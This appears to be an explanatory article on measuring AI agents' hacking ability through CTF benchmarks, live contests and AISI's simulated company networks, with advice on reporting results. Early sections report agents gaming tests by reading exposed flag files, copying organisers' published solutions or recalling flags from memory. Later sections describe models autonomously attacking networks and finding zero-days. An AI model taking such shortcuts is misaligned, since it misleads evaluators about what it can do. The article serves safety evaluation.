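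An agent can solve a challenge honestly without demonstrating an exploit. Some beginners' challenges contain nothing to exploit, because the intended solution is to search a file for the flag. An honest solution to one of these can look like a shortcut, because the method has no access to the official solutions and counts a step as an exploit only if it goes beyond gathering information. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even human reviewers can't always tell honest solutions from shortcuts on very easy challenges. Listing the readable text in a program, for example, may be sensible analysis or may simply reveal a flag that the organisers failed to hide.

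In other cases, the test environment is at fault. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file they weren't supposed to see. Reading such a file is normal, since most challenges begin with looking through the available files. But solving the challenge this way doesn't show whether the agent has the skill it was meant to test.

Faulty environments can lead agents to take other shortcuts. When Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website in one Cybench challenge, it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. On an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. A scorer that checks only the flag would count both as successes, even though neither challenge was working.

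Only five of the 240 challenges exposed their flag to all six models. On many others, some models demonstrated an exploit and others didn't, so deleting a short list of bad challenges wouldn't solve the problem. A simple automatic filter didn't solve it either. Milner and colleagues tried one based on the command that first revealed the flag, and it marked 28% of the flags with an exploit behind them and 29% of those without adequate support.

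Counting only flags with a demonstrated exploit lowers all six models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. Because the reductions are similar, shortcuts can't explain a large difference between a strong and a weak model in this study, though they can change the order of models with similar scores.

The nine recalled flags are less than 1% of the total, which is the strongest evidence that modern agents seldom get flags from memory. This evidence, too, leaves out remembered methods, because an agent that had read a solution during training and then carried it out would be counted among the 770 genuine solves.

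### Random flags and rewritten programs

When Dhakal and colleagues put random flags in the XBOW challenges, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3%, so a plain agent can score that high without remembering any flags. No one appears to have published matching runs with the original flags, which would show how much remembering them raises the score.

Rewriting a challenge is a better test of whether a model depends on recognising it. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that changes the code of a Python challenge without changing what the program does. The tool runs the official solution to check that the same attack still works. The team produced 24 versions of each of 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Nine models, four of them also with a high reasoning setting, attempted every version five times in a plain ReAct agent.

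| Version of the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| New names, plus all of these additions | 55.7% |
| Heavily obfuscated | 28.4% |

Changing the names in the code made almost no difference to scores, so the models weren't relying on familiar ones. Scores fell when the team combined several kinds of useless code, more likely because of the extra work than because the models no longer recognised the challenges. Tool calls nearly doubled as the agents searched long files for the few lines that mattered. Each run was limited to 200,000 tokens, and hitting that limit caused 97.9% of all failures in the study. Submitting three wrong flags caused only 1.1%. With a higher token limit, the models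 might have solved many more of the rewritten challenges.

The obfuscated versions provide indirect evidence about whether the models had memorised the flags. Obfuscation compresses the program and encrypts the text inside it, but the task description stays the same, and the flag should too. A model that remembered the flag could therefore submit it without reading the code. In three of the 16 challenges, running the program reveals the flag, and the models solved nearly all versions of those. If they solved every run on these three, the overall success rate of 28.4% implies a rate of only about 12% on the other 13. Some of those successes came from models that undid the obfuscation. The models therefore either remembered few of the flags or didn't submit the ones they remembered.

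Honarvar and colleagues chose only challenges that strong models could already solve, so their results may not apply to harder ones. They also tested models released between June and December 2025, while the Palisade experiments used GPT-4o.

### One model in two scaffolds

Contamination does not easily explain why GPT-4o went from solving 26 challenges to solving 71 with a new scaffold. The model had the same training data in both tests, and if it had memorized a flag, it could have submitted it on the first turn with either scaffold.

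The old scaffold may have prevented some of these submissions, because GPT-4o often had trouble giving flags in the right format. But even if all nine flags from Palisade's memory test were memorised, and GPT-4o needed the new scaffold to submit them, they would account for only nine of the 45 additional challenges.

Remembered methods are harder to rule out. A model that writes its thoughts before acting may recall a published solution it wouldn't otherwise have used, and better tools may then let it carry out the steps. In that case, the scaffold would have caused the higher score, but partly by helping the model remember these challenges, so the gain would be smaller on new ones. Running GPT-4o in both scaffolds on challenges published after its training cutoff would measure the difference.

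Contamination is a bigger problem for comparisons where the model also changed, as with most of the rise in Cybench scores and the gap between Gemini Ultra 1.0 and OpenAI's models on InterCode-CTF.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a scaffold's advantage holds on new challenges. Averaged over the same three models, EnIGMA solved 16.3% of the NYU challenges and D-CIPHER solved 12.6%, a relative lead of about 30%. In the live contests, where the models couldn't have seen the solutions, EnIGMA solved 7.2% and D-CIPHER solved 5.3%, a relative lead of about 36%. The live difference was only ten solved challenges across all three models, which could be luck, but there is no sign that EnIGMA's advantage depended on memorized solutions.

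## How did plain agents do in live competitions?

Live contests rank agents against people and use new challenges, so memorised answers help less. In 2025, fairly plain agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest, but Claude solved none in two harder contests. By 2026, a coding agent with a one-line prompt could solve almost every challenge in at least one open contest, where the leading teams competed mainly on speed.

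### Two contests in March 2025

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov organised AI tracks at two Hack The Box contests. The first, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. To make it easy for AI teams to take part, the organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to another machine. They set the difficulty so that ReAct&Plan, the Palisade agent that had reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, should solve about half.

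Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those were AI teams, and one, Palisade, ran two agents.

| Agent | Design | Solved (of 20) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Custom scaffold, about 500 hours of development | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | Probably several copies of Claude with simple tools | 19 | 30 |
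| imperturbable | Modified EnIGMA and Claude Code, 17 hours of development | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Not described | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | Not described | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade ReAct&Plan | The 2024 design | 14 | 66 |

FCT was almost certainly Anthropic's entry. Petrov and Volkov list it as the team of a leading AI lab, and Anthropic reports the same rank and number of solved challenges for Claude.

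CAI's 20th place puts it in the top 5% of registered teams, or the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. No agent solved the last challenge. Hack The Box suggests it may have required capturing the program's state while it ran, or getting past complex obfuscation. According to Anthropic, about 14% of the human teams solved it. If that means 14% of the 152 human teams that solved at least one challenge, about 21 teams solved it, close to the 19 that finished ahead of CAI. The best human teams' lead may therefore have come mostly from this challenge.

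The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, began a week later and was much larger and more varied. Of its 8,129 human teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Of Palisade's three agents, Claude Code solved five, the coding agent Aider solved three and ReAct&Plan solved two.

Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's scaffolds weren't designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude Code solved at most five of the roughly 20 challenges that didn't require this, so that limitation can't have been its only problem.

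CAI's rank also needs correcting. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who built CAI, report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. The other teams then had days to overtake it.

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate the agents' 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at about one hour. They measured human time as the median time between a participant first opening a challenge and submitting its flag. This includes time the participant spent sleeping or working on something else, so it may overstate the effort and therefore the time horizon. CAI's early stop would lower the estimated time horizon.

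### Engineering and rank

More engineering barely improved an agent's rank in AI vs. Humans. CAI, which took 500 hours to develop, finished one place ahead of an off-the-shelf coding agent. An entry developed in 17 hours solved as many challenges and came 33rd. These agents ranked differently only because the organisers broke ties by speed, which depended on more than design. Anthropic's researcher was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that starting on time would have moved Claude from 30th to 22nd.

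The developer of the 17-hour entry spent much of the time adjusting prompts. The changes discouraged the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools it could use more easily.

At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as the next agent, which is stronger evidence that engineering helps. But part of that advantage came from being able to work with remote machines at all. Basic tools also made a large difference at picoCTF 2025, another contest that Anthropic entered. Claude progressed slowest when a researcher pasted challenges into the ordinary chat website, and much faster when it had access to Kali Linux. It solved 32 of the 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams.

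None of these results separates the scaffold's effect from the model's. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They wrote 17 new challenges for a 24-hour university contest and ran four agents on them, each with three Claude models. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. Agents that could plan over long sessions and use interactive tools did best, while those with a restricted or fixed set of tools stopped making progress early. The scaffold made little difference with weaker models, because all the agents scored similarly low.

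The second place is less impressive than it sounds. It belongs to the best of 12 combinations, and many of the opponents were beginners. Of the 41 contestants in the study, 17 had never played in a CTF before. These 41 also had an AI assistant, and Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The autonomous agents wrote their own prompts and avoided this problem.

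### Prizes for better elicitation

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance out of AI on a given task. An evaluator working alone may miss a better prompt or scaffold, but in an open contest many teams try different ones. Hundreds of CTF contests take place every year, so the bounties would mainly require prize money and coordination.

AI vs. Humans illustrates the elicitation gap. If the organisers had tested only Palisade's ReAct&Plan agent, which solved 14 challenges, they would have reported 70% instead of 95%. But Palisade's Claude Code entry also reached 95%, so the organisers could have found the gap by trying a second off-the-shelf agent, without outside teams. The paper doesn't name the models behind the two agents, so some of the gap may come from a newer model rather than better elicitation.

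The proposal also depends on who chooses to enter. The organisers invited nine startups that build hacking agents, expecting them to welcome the publicity, but none accepted. (CAI's developers approached the organisers on their own initiative.) Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies either serve private customers or already have other ways to prove themselves. The best agents may therefore stay away, so a low score in an open contest wouldn't show that agents can't score higher.

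The prizes totaled $7,500. Even if CAI's developers had won all of it, they would have earned $15 for each hour they spent on the agent. A small prize can attract teams that have already built an agent, but it is unlikely to pay for much new work.

It is also hard to compare agents with human teams, because people put in very different amounts of effort. In AI vs. Humans, 61% of the registered teams solved nothing, and many of them may never have tried. Some of the fastest players, however, told the organisers they had years of experience and knew the standard techniques. An agent's percentile is hard to interpret without knowing which of these people it includes. The choice of challenges also affects the comparison, since the organisers had picked categories that suited agents.

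### Harder contests in 2025

Claude's other results in 2025 depended heavily on the contest. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the most difficult events. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also failed to score, so Claude's result there shows only that it wasn't among the stronger teams. In a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams.

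CAI showed a similar pattern at an industrial-systems contest run by the security company Dragos. It led after seven hours but finished sixth. Its makers switched it off after 24 of the 48 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise the pause. But they also report that CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours, when it had run out of promising challenges, so more time might not have helped much.

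In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, in which human-only teams and teams using AI attempted the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) gives results for 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. People supervised the agents, so NeuroGrid didn't test autonomous agents.

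CAI won the AI track and its $50,000 prize. It uses the company's own model and consults others when a measure of uncertainty suggests another view would help. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), a human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore went too far at the time in concluding that jeopardy-style contests had become a "solved game" for well-engineered agents.

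### Open contests in 2026

Newer models have made some of the 2025 results out of date. The agents that Lee and colleagues entered in live contests averaged 6.3%, but they used older models such as GPT-4.1. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) cites an April 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118 of the 200 NYU challenges (59%) with an extended version of D-CIPHER. The older models had averaged 12.6% on that benchmark with D-CIPHER. The improvement may be smaller on new challenges.

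*CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026), a player's account of the BSidesSF 2026 contest, describes a similar change. Only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 teams did in 2026, when at least 25 teams solved even the least-solved challenge. The player opened a separate Claude Code session for each challenge, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the prompt "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress". With occasional steering, this solved almost every challenge on a $100-a-month subscription.

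It wasn't enough to reach the top ten. According to the player, those teams had automated everything, including watching for new challenges, starting several agents on each one and submitting the flags. The winner, Veria Labs, ran different models in parallel on the same challenge, while a coordinator model passed useful findings between them. A small model finished the easiest challenges quickly, and Opus worked more slowly on difficult ones. Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges, but Shapira points out that 15 other teams finished with the same score. The parallel models and the coordinator made the winner faster, but at this contest they added few or no flags beyond what simpler agents could get.

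Help Net Security reports that 15 teams completed every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, up from three in 2025, and that 17 of the top 25 teams had registered agent accounts. These figures from Hack The Box are consistent with agents helping teams, but they don't show that agents caused the increase, because Hack The Box also changed the set of challenges and the strongest teams were the most likely to use agents. The registered agents submitted only 4.2% of all flags.

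Several organisers have responded with new rules. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI, partly on the grounds that the most competitive strategy is now to optimise an agent instead of learning a challenge category. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division, saying some teams felt forced to use agents to keep up. In *ritsec 2026*, an organiser of another student contest says many players believe nobody could place well in the DiceGang team's 2026 qualifier without letting a model do some of the solving.

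The spread of agents makes these contests less useful for evaluation, because an agent's rank no longer shows how it compares with people working without AI. In an open contest in 2026, a plain agent that comes 50th may have lost mostly to other agents with more computing power. Contests that ban AI could still provide human solve times if players follow the rules.

### Contests that still resist agents

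In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that GPT-5.5 and newer models can now solve even medium-hard challenges in a single attempt. Debono works for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors and organises contests, and says that jeopardy scoreboards increasingly measure how many tokens a team can afford. OtterSec has offered $100,000 to organisers who try other formats. Debono's example of such a format is a shooting game in which teams reverse engineer the software and write bots to play against each other. Because the score depends on beating other teams, solving the basic problem isn't enough to win.

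Agents do less well in the most difficult contests. Include Security's player reports that agents still can't solve most challenges by themselves at DEF CON or hxp, another top contest, although they apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges in December 2025. Experienced players told the author that models struggle with poorly documented software and with types of challenge that have few published solutions.

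The DEF CON finals in August 2026 included plenty of unfamiliar material, such as a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emoji, according to Georgia Tech, whose students and researchers played for the winning team. The finals also use the attack-defence format. Georgia Tech doesn't say how much any team used AI, so the human victory isn't evidence that agents were of little help.

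The July 2026 final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, was a more direct test. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the organisers had built an autonomous agent, which The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes as a special guest. It came 18th in the general division, according to 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026), and a Japanese human team won. This is one agent at one event, and a different scaffold or model might have placed higher.

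A contest only for agents can separate those two causes. At DEF CON in August 2026, AI Village's *HalCTF* required every agent to send its requests to the same central model service. If all teams have the same models and similar token budgets, differences in their scores come mainly from their scaffolds and luck.

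## What does a score say about real hacking ability?

Benchmarks and live contests use challenges designed to be solvable. Real attackers have no such guarantee, so an agent could find every flag in a benchmark and still be unable to break into a company. In 2026, AISI tested for this gap by running the same models on separate challenges and on simulated company networks.

### What a challenge leaves out

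A CTF challenge gives the agent a file or a web address, and the agent can assume it contains a weakness. A real intruder must first work out which of an organisation's machines are reachable and which are worth attacking.

Contest players also know that a weakness exists, so when one idea fails they can be sure that another will work. Someone examining ordinary software may spend a week on a program with no exploitable flaw. False alarms also waste more time there, because somebody has to investigate each one, whereas a contest simply rejects a wrong flag. XBOW's experts examined Claude Mythos Preview and, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the model found real weaknesses in a protective layer of the Chromium browser where earlier models had raised only false alarms. XBOW rated the model lower on tasks that require judgement.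 XBOW also found that access to a running system often matters more than access to source code, since many weaknesses come from how separate parts are configured and combined.

Most challenges involve one machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take experts hours, days or weeks. An intruder has to remember which password came from which computer and notice, much later, where else it might work.

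Nobody is watching a benchmark container either, so an agent can scan everything and guess thousands of passwords without a defender shutting it out.

All of this tends to make real attacks harder than challenges, but some real targets are easier. Challenge authors deliberately hide the weaknesses in their challenges, while a neglected company network may have old software and reused passwords. An agent that fails a difficult CTF challenge could still break into such a network.

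### Mythos Preview on AISI's tests

AISI sorts its private CTF challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Each score is an average of five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model scored more than 85% at apprentice level. The difference between those two scores understates how much harder the expert challenges are, because the model could use 20 times as many tokens on them.

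AISI also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues describe the scaffold as a standard ReAct-style agent with Kali Linux and some additional security tools. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

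The CTF score couldn't have predicted this result. If an agent had a 73% chance of success at each step and one failure ended the attack, it would complete all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. Completing all 32 three times in ten would require a 96% chance per step. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an expert CTF challenge, and the agent can retry a step that fails.

Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on separate challenges but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

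In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

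Both networks lacked active defenders and common defensive tools. The agent started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has been given access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A hardened network

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with better defences and no deliberate weaknesses. It published the results in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A security company helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separately managed sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection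 on its computers. The agent started without login details and had to recover the main administrator account's scrambled password in the research section.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

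Two of the objections to CTF scores don't apply to these runs, because the agents worked across many machines and nobody had planted a weakness for them to find. The objection about defences still partly applies, because the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

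A misconfigured router also helped the agents by letting them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

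The NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

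### What developers use instead of saturated CTFs

High CTF scores are of little use for risk decisions once every new model gets them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged.

Anthropic has moved towards tests on real software, such as CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce a known weakness in an open-source project from a general description. According to the *CyberGym* page of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic considers this benchmark more representative of real ability than CTF-style tests.

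| Model | CyberGym, one attempt per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |

CyberGym separates these models better than Cybench does, partly because it is harder and partly because it has 1,507 tasks. With that many tasks, luck typically changes a score by about one percentage point. That is far too little to explain Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6, but luck could explain Opus 4.6's two-point lead over Sonnet 4.6.

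CyberGym still gives the model a rough description of each weakness, which also reveals that the weakness exists. The weaknesses are public too, so the model's training data may include information about them. Both problems disappear when a model finds a zero-day, a weakness that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which means that under the right conditions the model can find and exploit unknown flaws, or zero-days, without human oversight (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities, where it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports further zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices.

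These discoveries are better evidence of real ability than a CTF score, but they make poor benchmarks. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. A count of discoveries also means little without the number of programs searched and the money spent.

People making risk decisions have to consider safeguards as well as ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled, so its results show what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

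### Successes and failures

A genuine solution shows that the model can solve that challenge with that scaffold and budget, but a failure doesn't rule out success with a different set-up. With a new scaffold, for example, GPT-4o solved most of the InterCode-CTF challenges it had failed earlier.

A newer example is Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer checkpoint completed the simulation a month later.

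A perfect score doesn't show how much more an agent could do. GPT-6.2 Astra might solve a much harder network than Zero Energy, and AISI says the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it has reported. A perfect score doesn't guarantee reliability either, because an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs has about a 7% chance of winning 12 out of 12.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that some sceptics of these tests point to GPT-5.5, which equalled Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks but didn't lead to a catastrophe when it was released. This is fair evidence that a high score doesn't mean immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the model's hacking ability, because safeguards may have stopped attackers, and attackers may need time to build a working operation around it.

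One objection to the asymmetry between successes and failures is that it makes the claim that a model has a hidden ability impossible to disprove. If an evaluator can always blame a failure on the scaffold, no low score can count as evidence that the model is safe.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the evaluator has tried harder to bring that ability out. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack. If the set-up would bring out the ability in a capable model only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to 41%. If it would do so 95% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistently low Cybench scores across different scaffolds are therefore much better evidence of a real limit than one low score would be.

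It also helps to test whether a model fails with a good agent and a budget that a particular kind of attacker could afford, because nobody can show that it would fail with unlimited money and an ideal scaffold.

### When to stop testing

Wei and colleagues advise raising the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and publishing the evidence. Evaluators can also use this as a stopping rule, and readers can see from the evidence whether a low score came from a tight limit.

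The curve is reliable only with enough runs. If an agent fails a task ten times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper bound below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those 59 runs would cost about $9,900 for one model on one network.

A plateau may also reflect the scaffold rather than the model, as it may have for the Qwen agent. Evaluators should therefore repeat at least part of the test with a second scaffold before treating the plateau as the model's limit.

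Some tests can't yet satisfy the rule. For example, AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have done better on The Last Ones with more than 100 million tokens. Evaluators should report such a result as a minimum.

AISI limits runs to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, so that it can compare old and new models under the same limit. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, solved one of the longest tasks on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, however, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A low limit therefore works for measuring a trend, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires a much higher one.

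### What to report

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluator produced it. Seven items cover most of the problems that have affected CTF results.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact checkpoint, reasoning setting, and whether safeguards were on |
| Scaffold | Prompt, tools and history kept, preferably with the code |
| Budgets | Turns, tokens, time and money per run, and how many failures hit a limit |
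| Attempts | Pass@1 and pass@k, with the number of runs |
| Excluded tasks | A list with reasons, and the score if they count as failures |
| Plain baseline | The score of a good general-purpose agent with the same model and budget |
| Traces | The full record of each session |

Traces are the hardest of these to publish because they may help someone repeat a successful attack, and published solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can avoid both problems by showing the traces to independent reviewers in confidence. Confidential review matters most for zero-days, where Irregular withholds the technical details because some of the flaws may still exist in systems in use. Without it, outsiders have to trust the result until the maintainers have fixed the software.
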